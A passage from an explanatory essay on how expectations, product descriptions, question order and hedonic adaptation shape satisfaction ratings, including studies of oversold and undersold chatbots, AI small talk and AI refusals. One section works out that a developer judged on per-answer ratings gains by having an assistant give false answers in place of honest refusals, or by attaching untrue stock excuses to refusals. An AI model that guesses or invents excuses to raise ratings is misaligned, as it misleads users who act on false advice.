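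Overselling led to higher ratings after use, but underselling produced the larger upward revision. Both results will occur whenever the effect of a description fades without disappearing. Suppose the oversold group's average rating for intelligence fell from 5.46 before use to 5.25 after, and the undersold group's rose from 4.79 to 4.95. (The figures after use are invented.) The oversold group's average would still be 0.30 points higher, but its revision would be −0.21, compared with +0.16 for the undersold group, a difference of 0.37 in favor of underselling.

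If the oversold group rates the system higher than the undersold group before use, and the gap narrows but doesn't close after use, overselling looks better when judged by the final ratings, while underselling looks better when judged by the change in ratings. For intelligence, the gap before use was 0.67, so the two measures give opposite results whenever the remaining gap is between 0 and 0.67.

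The upward revision is weaker evidence about the effect of underselling than it might appear. Participants rated statements such as "I think that I will find this chatbot useful" (*E*) before the tasks and "I found this chatbot useful" (*P*) afterwards. The revision is disconfirmation calculated by subtraction (*P* − *E*), so it rises automatically when *E* falls. Even if the descriptions had no effect on what people thought after use, the undersold group's revision would be 0.67 points higher than the oversold group's.

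A direct question avoids this problem. After each task, participants also answered whether the chatbot had fallen short of their expectations (scored 1), met them (2) or exceeded them (3).

| Task | Oversold | Matched | Undersold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreating an image | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.69 |
| Job application message | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.26 |
| Funny acronyms | 2.06 | 1.98 | 2.37 |

Underselling had a clear advantage only for the acronyms (*p* = 0.013), and that comparison doesn't adjust for the undersold group's better models, which also wrote better acronyms. The acronym task always came last and was the most open-ended, so we can't tell whether descriptions matter more for creative work or their effect had built up over the session.

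Which description earns an assistant better ratings can therefore depend on the question the company asks. The shop in the earlier example has a reason to call its assistant its most advanced yet if it reports the average answer to "How useful was our assistant?", but to call the same assistant basic if it asks "Was our assistant better than you expected?" A manager who sees only one of these figures could sincerely conclude that the assistant had improved.

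The ratings after use suggest assimilation, broadly in line with the meta-analyses of ordinary products and services. But Morabito and colleagues measured impressions of usefulness and intelligence, not satisfaction. They also ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, relying instead on finding the same pattern in two separate scales. The study lasted one session, so it can't show whether what people read about a model on the first day would still influence them after daily use.

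### What people produced

The descriptions did not noticeably affect the quality of the work, which GPT-5 scored against a rubric. Each step up in the model's real tier raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations. A step up in the description, from undersold to matched or from matched to oversold, was associated with an increase of only 0.14, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.28). A small benefit from overselling is still possible.

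On the acronym task, the oversold group sent more and shorter messages in quick succession, often as commands, while the undersold group wrote longer messages and treated the task more as a collaboration. The researchers suggest that oversold users kept trying again because they expected something better. But some of them may have needed more attempts because they had weaker models.

The quality score for the work had almost no link to the change in usefulness ratings (−0.01) and a weak link to the change in intelligence ratings (0.11). Whether the chatbot had met expectations predicted these changes much better (0.47 and 0.50), as did a gain in people's confidence that they could do the tasks with it. Morabito and colleagues conclude that users are still rating the chatbot on how it was described rather than on how it performed.

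The experiment shows that descriptions influence ratings, but it can't show that they matter more than quality, for two reasons. First, the change in ratings itself measures whether the chatbot beat expectations, so it is bound to be related to answers to a question about the same thing. Second, the quality scores were noisy, which makes any real link with quality look weaker. GPT-5's scores correlated with the average of three human raters at only about 0.30, roughly as well as the raters agreed with one another.

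The researchers extend their warning to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Their argument is weaker there because the site normally hides the models' names until after the vote. It applies better to ratings that companies collect in their own products, where users know which model they chose and may be paying extra for it.

### Beliefs about what kind of system it is

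Descriptions can also change what kind of thing people think an AI system is. In a 2023 experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, participants who expected a caring chatbot reported a more positive interaction with it, according to Scientific American. Everyone used the same chatbot, but its replies differed because people wrote to it differently depending on what they believed. A description of a chatbot can therefore change the conversation that people go on to rate. The street-cleanliness experiments didn't have this complication, because a statement about clean streets couldn't change the photographs people saw next.

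*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that introducing language models as companions changed people's beliefs about the models' mental capacities. These beliefs could affect which behaviour seems appropriate, but they are not ratings. Morabito and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhu and others in which people rated content lower when it carried an AI label, regardless of its quality.

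### Preparing users for an imperfect assistant

Designers who want to prepare users for errors often start with *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019). The researchers built a scheduling assistant that highlighted meeting requests in emails. People in pretests expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50% to disappoint most users.

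The researchers made two versions of a system that highlights meeting requests in emails, each correct on 10 of 20 emails. One highlighted eight emails that contained no request and missed two that did. The other missed eight requests and highlighted two emails without one. The researchers expected people to prefer the version with fewer false alarms, but users found the one with fewer misses more acceptable (5.65 against 5.12 on a 7-point scale) and rated its accuracy 13 percentage points higher. Users can easily ignore a false highlight, but when the system misses a request, they have to read the email carefully and enter the meeting by hand.

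The researchers then tried three ways of preparing users:

- An accuracy indicator displayed the 50% figure on a gauge. In a preliminary study, it lowered the accuracy people expected by about 11 percentage points.
- An explanation showed example sentences and how the assistant would classify them, which made people feel that they understood it better.
- A slider let people choose between more detections and fewer, with a note about the errors each setting would cause. It made them feel more in control.

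In the main study, people who had seen one of these gave the version that missed requests higher ratings than people who had seen none. Acceptance was 5.23 compared with 4.56, and satisfaction was 4.43 compared with 3.86. Ratings of the version that gave false alarms did not rise, because its users were already fairly content and there was little disappointment to prevent.

Without preparation, acceptance of the version that missed requests fell by 0.81 points between the start and end of the study. With the slider, it fell by only 0.17. The indicator also seemed to limit the fall, to 0.29, but the evidence was weak, and the explanation had no significant effect. Each group had only around 20 people, and the three techniques did not differ significantly from one another.

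The slider's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that preparation works by correcting expectations. The researchers had decided in advance which errors the assistant would make on the 20 emails, so moving the slider seems not to have changed its performance. People may have accepted the errors more readily because they felt they had chosen them. Preparation also did not change their speed or accuracy on the task. As with the hospital's padded waiting times, users may have felt better (*S*) even though the service was the same.

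Kocielnik and colleagues found that preparing people for errors raised ratings, but a modest description seems to have lowered them in the experiment by Morabito and colleagues. The tasks may explain the difference. People can easily check whether an assistant failed to highlight an email asking for lunch at 1:30, just as they can check a waiting time, but their view of how funny an acronym is is much more open to suggestion. The descriptions also differed in honesty. The 2019 indicator accurately described an assistant that people had overestimated, while the 2026 page shown to the undersold group described a good model as worse than it was.

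### Small talk

Expectations also affect how people judge an assistant's manner. In *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward*, Dharmaputri, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) showed people a dialogue with an AI sales representative, with or without small talk. The small talk lowered satisfaction from 5.79 to 4.91, or about 0.6 standard deviations, although companies add it to make customers feel welcome. In a second experiment, the drop was smaller, from 5.90 to 5.27.

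People who read the small talk were more likely to say that the conversation was awkward and not what they expected. The researchers think the awkwardness caused the lower satisfaction. That is plausible, but participants answered all these questions about the same dialogue, so a general dislike of it could have influenced every answer.

Satisfaction was much higher when the representative's small talk related to the purchase (4.92) than when it didn't (3.69). For example, a question about coffee preferences suits a shop that sells coffee machines better than a remark about the flu season. These participants weren't making a purchase of their own, and customers who chat with an assistant regularly may find small talk less strange.

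### Refusals and false answers

An assistant can give a disclaimer at the moment it applies by admitting that it doesn't know an answer, and the wording of that admission affects how satisfied people are. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, asked 599 people to rate answers to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some answers were true and some were false but believable. The AI system refused to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group.

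Some groups saw only a refusal. Others also saw a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. When refusals were rare, adding a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a 5-point scale. When refusals were twice as common, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Users may accept an occasional excuse but see repeated ones as a sign of incompetence.

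The researchers had assigned the reasons, which did not describe any real search for information, so the gain for rare refusals came from the wording alone. A company could get the same gain by attaching a stock excuse to every refusal, whether or not it was true.

People were much more satisfied with false answers, which scored about 3.0, than with any kind of refusal. True answers scored about 3.8. On average, participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, so they weren't simply fooled, and they still seem to have valued getting an answer. But they rated each response separately and never had to choose between a false answer and a refusal to the same question.

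This gives a developer who is judged on ratings of individual answers a reason to prefer guessing. In the group that saw four unexplained refusals, refusals averaged 1.24 and false answers 3.03. If the system had given false answers instead of refusing, and people had rated them like the others, its average over the 18 questions would have risen by

4 × (3.03 − 1.24) / 18 ≈ 0.40.

That is a large gain on a 5-point scale, and it would come entirely from replacing honest refusals with errors.

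At the end, participants rated the whole system's warmth, competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. A developer who looked only at this final score would see little harm in refusing and miss the serious problem visible in the ratings of individual answers. However, people with a strong dislike of uncertainty rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. They were also worse than others at telling true answers from false ones.

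Participants also rated a system's answers as no more accurate when it sometimes declined to answer, although Nahar and colleagues had thought refusals might increase trust in its answers. In practice, refusals may reduce satisfaction less than these figures suggest, because the researchers supplied the questions, nobody had to act on the answers, and participants learned that some were false only after they had finished rating. Someone who follows false legal advice and loses a deposit would presumably be less satisfied with it, but may already have given it a good rating.

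## Why gains from lowered expectations fade

If a warning leads a customer to expect little from the shop's chatbot and it then solves her problem, she will expect more next time. Laurens Debo predicted something similar for the emergency department, where patients would learn to subtract the padding from the announced wait. Ratings raised by lowering expectations should therefore fall back even if the service stays the same. Psychologists once thought that nearly every gain in happiness fades like this, but later studies found that people adapt to some changes only partly or not at all.

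### How quickly the surprises run out

A simple model of learning from experience assumes that people close a fixed share of the gap between what they expected and what they got:

*E*(*t*+1) = *E*(*t*) + *α*(*P* − *E*(*t*)).

Here *t* counts visits and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, is the speed of learning. Suppose a customer always perceives the chatbot's performance as 7 out of 10, and *α* = 0.5. If she starts by expecting 7, nothing surprises her. If a warning has lowered her expectation to 5, her visits go as follows.

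| Visit | Expectation | Surprise (*P* − *E*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 6.875 | 0.125 |

The surprises add up to at most 4, however often she comes back. In general, lowering the starting expectation by *d* produces a surprise of *d*(1 − *α*)^(*t*−1) on visit *t* and a total of at most *d*/*α*. Over 20 visits, a total of 4 averages only 0.2 per visit.

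The effect lasts longer if customers learn slowly. With *α* = 0.1, the total is 20 and the surprise takes about seven visits to halve. The effect also lasts longer if customers rarely return, because only the first row of the table applies to someone who buys once. A shop with mostly new customers could keep its average up for years with the same warning. An assistant that people use every day would lose almost all of the benefit within a week at *α* = 0.5.

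To surprise the same customer by 2 points on every visit, the shop would have to push her expectation back down from 6 to 5 each time. If the chatbot worked on every visit, she would presumably stop believing the shop's repeated warnings about it.

The shop could also hold back improvements and release them gradually. Suppose its developers can raise performance from 7 to 9. If they release the whole improvement at once, a customer who expected 7 gets surprises of 2, 1, 0.5 and so on. If they release it in four steps of 0.5, one before each visit, the surprises are 0.5, 0.75, 0.88 and 0.94 before they start to shrink. The surprises total 4 in both cases, but with the gradual release she gets performance of 7.5, 8 and 8.5 on the first three visits instead of 9.

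Gradual release is worse for her, but it makes satisfaction rise from one visit to the next, while releasing everything at once makes it peak and then decline. A team that has to show a higher average every month therefore has a reason to prefer gradual release. The reason is stronger if two 1-point surprises please people more than one 2-point surprise, because gradual release would then also raise total satisfaction.

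People's expectations may not follow experience as closely as they do in the model. Hjortskov (2019), in *Citizen Expectations and Satisfaction Over Time*, used a panel survey of parents with children in Danish public schools to test whether earlier expectations, perceived performance and satisfaction influence later expectations. The evidence suggests that part of people's expectations persists from one survey to the next and part adapts.

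The model gains a stable part if expectations also drift back toward a personal baseline *B*, closing a share *β* of that gap at each visit. The surprise then settles at *β*(*P* − *B*)/(*α* + *β*) instead of zero. With *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 0.1, a pessimist whose baseline is 5 continues to be pleasantly surprised by 0.4 points on every visit. But a company's warning probably changes the expectation for the next visit and leaves the baseline alone. In that case, the drift helps erase the warning's effect, and the total extra surprise from the warning falls from *d*/*α* to *d*/(*α* + *β*), or from 5 to 4 points.

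### The cost of expecting less

The pleasure of a surprise also wears off, and a low expectation is unpleasant in itself. Both effects appear in the equation for momentary happiness in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014). In the study, 26 people in a brain scanner each made 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. When they chose the gamble, they waited six seconds for the result. Every two or three choices, they moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment.

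The equation that best explained their answers was

Happiness(*t*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁ Σ *γ*^(*t*−*j*) CR*ⱼ* + *w*₂ Σ *γ*^(*t*−*j*) EV*ⱼ* + *w*₃ Σ *γ*^(*t*−*j*) RPE*ⱼ*,

where each sum runs over all the choices *j* made so far, and:

- *w*₀ is a constant that differs from person to person.
- CR is the certain reward, the amount a person received by taking the safe option. It is zero if they gambled.
- EV is the expected value of a gamble they chose, meaning the average of its two outcomes.
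- RPE is the reward prediction error, the actual outcome minus the expected value. It is disconfirmation measured in money.
- *γ* is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which gives older events less weight.

The average forgetting factor was 0.61, so winning £1 five choices ago had only 0.61⁵, or about 8%, of the effect of winning it just now. People's money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51 during the session, but their happiness went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, a fall that could be due to chance.

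Rutledge and colleagues repeated the task with 22 people who could always see their total earnings and with 21 people who saw the results of only some gambles. Some people took part in more than one of these laboratory experiments. Another 18,420 unpaid players then used a smartphone version, in which they made 30 choices for points and rated their happiness 12 times. In every sample, the average weights on guaranteed rewards, expected values and prediction errors were positive, and prediction errors had a larger weight than expected values.

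A prediction error is the reward minus the expected value, so the effect of a gamble, before any forgetting, can be rewritten as

*w*₃ × reward + (*w*₂ − *w*₃) × EV.

A lower expectation makes people happier once they know the outcome, because *w*₃ is larger than *w*₂. Until then, it makes them less happy, because only the positive *w*₂ term applies. People who never learn the outcome get only the loss in happiness. In the experiment that hid some results, people were happier after choosing a gamble with a higher expected value even when they never saw how it turned out.

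The researchers give the example of an airline that has to announce a one-hour delay. According to their model, the average passenger would end up happier if the airline had first announced a 50% chance of a six-hour delay. If each hour counts as a loss of one unit and the alternative was no delay, the expected delay is three hours, so the first announcement changes happiness by −3*w*₂. A one-hour delay is then two hours better than expected, which adds 2*w*₃. With invented weights of *w*₂ = 4 and *w*₃ = 7, happiness falls by 12 points and then rises by 14, ignoring forgetting. The net effect is positive only if *w*₃ is more than 1.5 times *w*₂. Rutledge and colleagues add that raising such an extreme possibility could harm the airline in other ways.

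The equation also suggests why a real improvement should outlast a lowered expectation. If people receive the same reward repeatedly until they fully expect it, prediction errors disappear, but the expected value still counts each time, and its total contribution settles at *w*₂ × EV / (1 − *γ*). Raising the reward by one unit therefore adds a lasting *w*₂ / (1 − *γ*), about 2.6 times *w*₂ when *γ* is 0.61. Lowering only the expectation adds nothing lasting, because the expectation returns to its earlier level.

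This extends the equation beyond what the experiments tested. Participants saw the stakes of each gamble and knew that the two outcomes were equally likely, so nobody misled them. They also had no time to form habits. They reported how happy they felt rather than how satisfied they were with a service. A forgetting rate measured over a few choices in a game also can't be applied to weekly visits to a shop.

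*Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* fitted a version of the equation to one laboratory dataset, two online datasets and one clinical dataset, and also found the larger weight on prediction errors in all four. But some surprises affect happiness more than others. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) used a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability, so only surprises about probability helped people choose better. Happiness followed those surprises and not surprises about the amount of money. If the same is true of services, people may get little pleasure when a service beats an estimate they already know is padded.

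### Adaptation to lasting changes

Psychologists use the term hedonic adaptation for the way a lasting change affects people's feelings less over time. In 1971, Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell compared it to a treadmill. *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) explains the theory that emotions adjust to circumstances much as the nose stops noticing a constant smell. According to the theory, people react briefly to good and bad events, return to a neutral state and then pursue the next goal, wrongly believing it will make them happier.

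Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman offered the first evidence in 1978 by comparing lottery winners, people paralysed in accidents and a control group. The winners were only slightly happier than the controls, a difference that could have been due to chance, and the accident victims were less unhappy than most people would have guessed. In an influential 1984 review, Ed Diener treated all three groups as about equally happy.

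The data did not support such a strong reading. In 2006, Diener and two colleagues calculated from the same data that the accident victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the controls, which most psychologists would consider a large gap. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026) lists further problems: the samples were small, the lottery prizes were modest, nobody repeated the study, and the researchers questioned people only once, so they could not observe anyone adapting.

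Panel studies, which question the same people year after year, are better suited to this. German data analysed by Richard Lucas and others showed that people were happier around the time of their wedding and then returned to their earlier level, as the theory predicts. But widows and widowers took about eight years to recover almost completely. Lucas also followed people in two national panels for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Those with a certified disability of 100% ended up 1.20 standard deviations less satisfied with their lives than before, with very little sign of adaptation.

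The apparent return to normal happiness after a wedding was partly a result of starting the comparison too late. Many Germans live together before marrying, and a later analysis found that people became happier when they moved in with a partner and stayed happier than they had been when single. In the disability study, many participants were older people whose health may have kept getting worse, so their lack of recovery is weak evidence of how a younger person would adjust after an accident.

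Unemployment provides a sharper test. The theory predicts that people will recover while they are out of work and be unusually happy when they find a job, because they will compare it with the bad period they just left. Replication Index reports that life satisfaction instead stays low during unemployment and recovers after people find work, but does not rise above the level of people who never lost their jobs. Early studies found lasting harm after re-employment, but that result did not hold up when researchers controlled better for other differences.

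If people adapted fully to everything, improving a service would raise ratings for no longer than lowering expectations would. The panel studies make full adaptation unlikely, although losing a job affects someone far more than a faster refund does. They also suggest that people who keep having the same problem may stay dissatisfied with it even after they learn to expect it.

Whether a gain appears to last can depend on the question. In a randomised trial in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, very poor families received prefabricated houses to replace shelters made of materials such as cardboard and tin. Their satisfaction with their housing rose substantially and stayed higher. Their satisfaction with their quality of life also rose, but that gain disappeared within about 28 months. Replication Index suggests that people stop noticing the house, so they don't think of it when they judge their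 lives as a whole. This fits the view that people answer such questions by drawing on what they remember at the time. So a company that asks only "How satisfied are you with us overall?" could see the effect of a real improvement vanish from its ratings while customers still benefit from it and would say so if asked about it directly.

### Fading feelings and rising aspirations

Suppose a shop's assistant used to answer in 20 seconds and now answers in two. Customers are delighted at first, but a year later their ratings are back where they started. They may have stopped enjoying the speed, in which case they feel no better than before the change. Or they may enjoy it as much as ever but now think any decent assistant should answer in two seconds, in which case they still feel better but their ratings don't show it. They may also have come to use the numbers on the scale differently.

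Daniel Kahneman called this rise in standards the aspiration treadmill. In *The sad tale of the aspiration treadmill* (Kahneman, 2008), he traced the idea to conversations with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, who was convinced that Californians were happier than most people. Surveys showed that Californians were not especially satisfied with their lives. Treisman argued that they were used to a pleasant life and expected more from it, so they could feel happier than other people without giving higher ratings.

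If that were right, good circumstances should improve people's feelings more than their satisfaction. Kahneman and his collaborators tested this by asking large samples of women to reconstruct a day in detail and say how they had felt during each part. Instead, teachers at highly rated and poorly rated schools differed more in their satisfaction with work than in how they felt while working. Income, marriage and education also had a larger effect on satisfaction than on feelings. The team had been so sure of the hypothesis that they misread the first results as confirming it.

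Kahneman gave up the idea, though he still found it attractive. He also pointed to a Gallup survey of more than 130,000 people in 126 countries, in which answers on the Cantril ladder correlated at over 0.40 with the country's GDP per head. If people's standards had kept pace with their country's wealth, the correlation should have been much weaker.

Those findings count against aspirations as a general explanation for flat ratings, but they don't show that aspirations never rise, because Kahneman's team compared different people instead of following the same people as their circumstances improved. The economist Richard Easterlin had argued in *Income and Happiness* (Easterlin, 2001) that material aspirations grow with income over people's lives and cancel much of the benefit. People don't foresee this, so they expect to be happier than they turn out to be. According to Replication Index,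 rising aspirations are still one of the main reasons gains fail to accumulate, and are likely to matter most where people compare themselves with others, as they do with income.

Rising aspirations would also be a problem for a company that promises little. A customer who repeatedly gets better service than promised may come to think she is owed the better service, and a modest promise about the next visit would not change that.

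### Why it can be useful to adapt

Expectations that keep catching up make it hard to stay happy, but they may help people to learn. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, explored this with reinforcement learning, a method in which a computer program, or agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Their agents searched for food on a grid. Finding it earned an objective reward of 1, but each agent learned from a subjective reward with up to three parts:

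subjective reward = *w*₁ × *r* + *w*₂ × (*r* − *Q*) + *w*₃ × (*r* − *ρ*).

Here *r* is the objective reward, *Q* is the agent's current estimate of that action's value in that place, and *ρ* is an aspiration level that the researchers set. The term with *Q* makes the reward depend on expectations, which change with experience. The weights are separate from those in Rutledge and colleagues' equation.

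The researchers used subjective reward as a stand-in for happiness. In an agent that learned only from the difference between reward and expectation, it rose briefly on the first few visits to the food, then stayed flat for the rest of the agent's life.

Expectations helped when the food moved every 1,250 steps. An agent that learned only from objective rewards valued the old location so highly that it stayed there long after the food had gone. It collected 840 units of food on average, compared with 1,483 for the agent that learned from expectations. An agent with both expectations and an aspiration level collected 2,846.

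In a separate task, Dubey and colleagues had agents choose among ten options whose payoffs kept changing. The agent whose aspiration level rose a little at every step earned more than the others but became steadily less happy. The researchers caution that results from such simple environments may not carry over to people. Their agents also had no one to compare themselves with and could not choose their own aspirations.

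Aspirations could also be too low. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would get a subjective reward of 0.1 from every empty square, because the square's actual reward of 0 was above that level. It would keep returning to those squares and most likely never find the food. Users whose expectations stayed low might likewise give a mediocre assistant high ratings and see no reason to try a better one.

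## How question wording, scales and order change the answer

Ratings can change even when the service and people's expectations stay the same, because answers also depend on the question's wording, the response scale and earlier questions. One of the largest known effects of this kind hid much of the damage from a financial crisis in a national survey of Americans' well-being.

### Political questions before the ladder

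In January 2008, the polling company Gallup began interviewing 1,000 Americans a night about their health and well-being. The interview included the Cantril ladder, on which people rate their lives from 0 to 10. Because it was an election year, Gallup also asked how people planned to vote and what they thought of the president. Its statisticians knew that earlier questions can influence later answers, so they put the political questions first, immediately before the ladder.

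Ladder scores then moved when Gallup changed the political questions. To find out why, from 6 January 2009 it put those questions to only a random half of each night's sample. The economist Angus Deaton found in *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of America* that people who had answered political questions placed their lives about 0.6 of a rung lower than people who had not. In the same survey, unemployed people placed themselves 0.8 of a rung below comparable full-time workers, so three-quarters of the population would have had to lose their jobs for unemployment alone to lower the national average by 0.6.

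Gallup described the questions as "fairly innocuous", and one only asked which party people identified with. Deaton's explanation is that Americans disliked politics so much that a reminder of it made their own lives seem worse. Only 25% approved of Congress at the time. *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation* (Deaton and Stone, 2016) found that the effect depended on what people thought of the subject. A question about the direction of the country lowered life ratings only among those who disapproved of it, and African Americans rated their lives higher after a question about President Obama's performance. The political questions also made older people look better off relative to younger ones, so they changed comparisons between groups as well as the national average.

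On 6 April 2009, Gallup added a transition question between the political questions and the ladder question: "Now thinking about your personal life, are you satisfied with your personal life today?" The gap in ladder ratings between the two halves of the sample fell from 0.6 of a rung to less than 0.1. The World Happiness Report (2013) puts the reduction at over 80%.

That fix created another misleading trend. Half the sample gave higher answers, and the national average rose more than at any other time in three years. According to Deaton, a real improvement of that size would have required income per head to more than double. Anyone reading the uncorrected figures would have concluded that Americans had recovered from the crisis by spring 2009, even though unemployment was still rising. In Deaton's corrected series, the average fell from 7.07 in January 2008 to 6.99 in December 2010, so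 the effect of the political questions was more than seven times as large as the change in well-being over the whole period. Gallup later raised its published average for 2008 from 6.5 to 6.8, and the share of Americans it classed as "thriving" from 45.1% to 48.9%.

Transition questions may not always work so well. The World Happiness Report warns that they can also affect answers, for instance by making people think mainly about their families. Stone, Walentynowicz and colleagues (2022) tested three ways of redirecting attention after a political question in 4,500 online participants, and only one helped. In a second, nationally representative sample of 906 people, they replicated only the harmful effect of the political question. That effect can also last, as people in Gallup's survey who had answered political questions were still 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied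 with their standard of living about sixteen questions later.

The World Happiness Report recommends asking about well-being near the start of a survey, and not straight after questions on subjects such as income, crime or politics. A company's ratings may rise when it first follows this advice. If a shop used to ask customers what had gone wrong before asking how satisfied they were, and then swapped the two questions, a higher average the next month would be weak evidence that its chatbot had improved.

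### What comes to mind

The usual explanation for such effects comes from *Reports of Subjective Well-Being* (Schwarz and Strack, 1999). In this account, people stop searching their memory once they have enough material for an answer they feel fairly sure of. Some things, such as a divorce or an illness, come to mind easily because people think about them often, and others because of a question they have just answered.

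In the best-known demonstration, Strack, Leonard Martin and Schwarz asked students how satisfied they were with their lives and how often they went on dates. The correlation between the answers was just below zero when the life question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first. The original paper, *Priming and communication* (1988), reports on 360 undergraduates. A later experiment found a similar pattern for satisfaction with marriage.

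| Specific question | Life first | Specific question first | Specific question first, with a joint introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating | close to 0 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Marriage | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

For the results in the last column, the researchers told people in advance that they would answer two questions about their well-being, and the correlation almost disappeared. Schwarz and Strack explain this by people's habit of trying not to repeat themselves in conversation. Someone who has just described her marriage, and sees that the next question belongs with the first, may take it to be about the rest of her life. When the researchers explicitly asked about life "aside from your marriage", the correlation was 0.20, about the same as when they introduced the two questions together.

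People can treat even near-synonyms as different when the same researcher asks about both. When two researchers with separate questionnaires asked people how happy they were and how satisfied they were with life, the answers correlated at 0.96, and satisfaction averaged 8.2. When one researcher asked both questions in a row, the correlation fell to 0.75 and average satisfaction to 7.4. People seem to have assumed that the researcher wouldn't ask the same thing twice, so they looked for a difference.

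A memory can also raise or lower an answer, depending on how people use it. In a 1985 experiment, Strack, Schwarz and Gschneidinger asked people to write down three good or three bad events in their lives, then measured their well-being on a scale from 1 to 11. People who recalled recent good events averaged 8.9, against 7.1 for recent bad ones. When the events were at least five years old, the order reversed, and people averaged 7.5 after good events and 8.5 after bad ones. People apparently counted recent events as part of their present lives (assimilation) but compared their present lives with the older events (contrast). A shop that reminds customers of a very good experience several years ago could therefore make its current service look worse.

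### From correlations to averages

The dating experiment shows a change in the correlation between dating and life satisfaction. After thinking about dating, students with many dates may rate their lives higher and students with few may rate them lower, leaving the average unchanged. To raise its average rating, a company has to remind customers of something most of them like.

Suppose that customers arrive at an overall rating by giving weight *w* to the aspect they have just been thinking about, which they rate *A*, and weight 1 − *w* to everything else, which they rate *B*. If a question raises the weight by Δ*w*, the average rating changes by

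Δ*w* × (mean of *A* − mean of *B*).

In an invented example, customers rate a shop assistant's politeness at 4.6 on average and the rest of the service at 3.6. If an earlier question about politeness raises its weight in the overall rating from 0.2 to 0.5, the average overall rating rises by 0.3. If customers instead think the two questions belong together and leave politeness out of the overall rating, its weight falls from 0.2 to 0 and the average drops by 0.2. The same change to a questionnaire can therefore raise ratings in one survey and lower them in another. In Gallup's case, most people had a low opinion of the subject the interviewer had just raised, so the average went down.

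### How much these effects matter

Schwarz and Strack concluded that people form a judgement of their well-being on the spot, rather than reporting a stable inner level. They noted that when interviewers asked the same question twice within an hour, the answers correlated at no more than 0.60. They also cited experiments in which finding a dime, or the result of a football match, changed how satisfied people said they were with their lives as a whole.

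Replication Index's *A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack's (1999) "Reports of Subjective Well-Being"* argues that this account relies on unrepresentative evidence. The dating and marriage experiments, both of which involved Strack, found unusually strong effects and had small samples, which often exaggerate effects. A 2005 meta-analysis by Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi found that earlier questions had only a small effect on average, with no consistent pattern across studies. People's scores on multi-question life satisfaction scales also correlated at over 0.8 with their scores a month later, which would be surprising if their answers depended mainly on passing thoughts.

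The low correlation within a single interview has two possible explanations. The questions in between might have changed people's second answer, or people might be imprecise when they turn a feeling into a number. Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, describes a study that could distinguish between them. Lucas and two colleagues asked about life satisfaction at the start and end of an hour-long interview with people who had also answered the question in earlier years. The two answers correlated at 0.62, close to the figure that Schwarz and Strack had cited. But both correlated about equally well with the answers from earlier years, at 0.40 to 0.50. If the interview had distorted the second answer, that answer should have matched the earlier years less well than the first did. The instability therefore looks mostly like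 random error, which tends to cancel out in the average of a large sample.

The evidence that mood and weather affect answers has also weakened. In 2013, Lucas and Nicole Lawless examined answers from more than a million Americans and found no reliable effect of the day's weather on life satisfaction. In nine experiments reported in 2017, Stevie Yap and others manipulated people's moods before asking about their lives and found small effects at most.

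Order effects have held up better when the two questions are closely related and one directly follows the other. According to Replication Index, nobody except Strack has reported effects as strong as those in the dating and marriage studies, but *Question order sensitivity of subjective well-being measures* (2016) reported correlations almost the same as those for marriage. Its experiment asked 648 people about their life satisfaction and health. The answers correlated at 0.313 when people rated their lives first, 0.508 when other questions separated the two, and 0.643 when they rated their health first.

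The differences were larger among people with chronic illnesses. This doesn't fit Schwarz and Strack's prediction that order effects would be small among people preoccupied with a problem, because they would think of it whatever the interviewer had just asked. Perhaps many people with a chronic illness don't have it in mind most of the time, or perhaps health affects their answers more once they think of it.

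Attentive people seem to be affected too. Hauser et al. (2016), in *Prior exposure to instructional manipulation*, replicated several classic survey effects and tested whether they shrank when people first answered a trick question that catches those who skip the instructions. Such questions make people more careful in reasoning tasks, but the survey effects stayed the same size.

Much of the disagreement between the two sides disappears when correlations and averages are considered separately. If a political question lowers every respondent's answer by 0.6, the average falls by 0.6, but the ranking of respondents and all the correlations stay the same. Lucas can therefore be right that individual answers are fairly stable and informative, while Deaton is right that one question can move the national average much more than a recession does. A constant shift is a bigger problem for a manager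 who compares this month's average with last month's than for someone studying which people are most satisfied.

An earlier question can also make an answer more accurate. In a second experiment from the 2016 health paper, 479 people estimated how long they would live, either before or after answering questions about whether their parents were still alive. Those whose parents had died gave lower estimates if they answered the questions about their parents first. The researchers recommended this order because parents' lifespans are useful evidence about one's own. By the same reasoning, a shop might get a more informative rating if it first asked whether the customer's problem had been solved, although the average would probably be lower.

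### Wording

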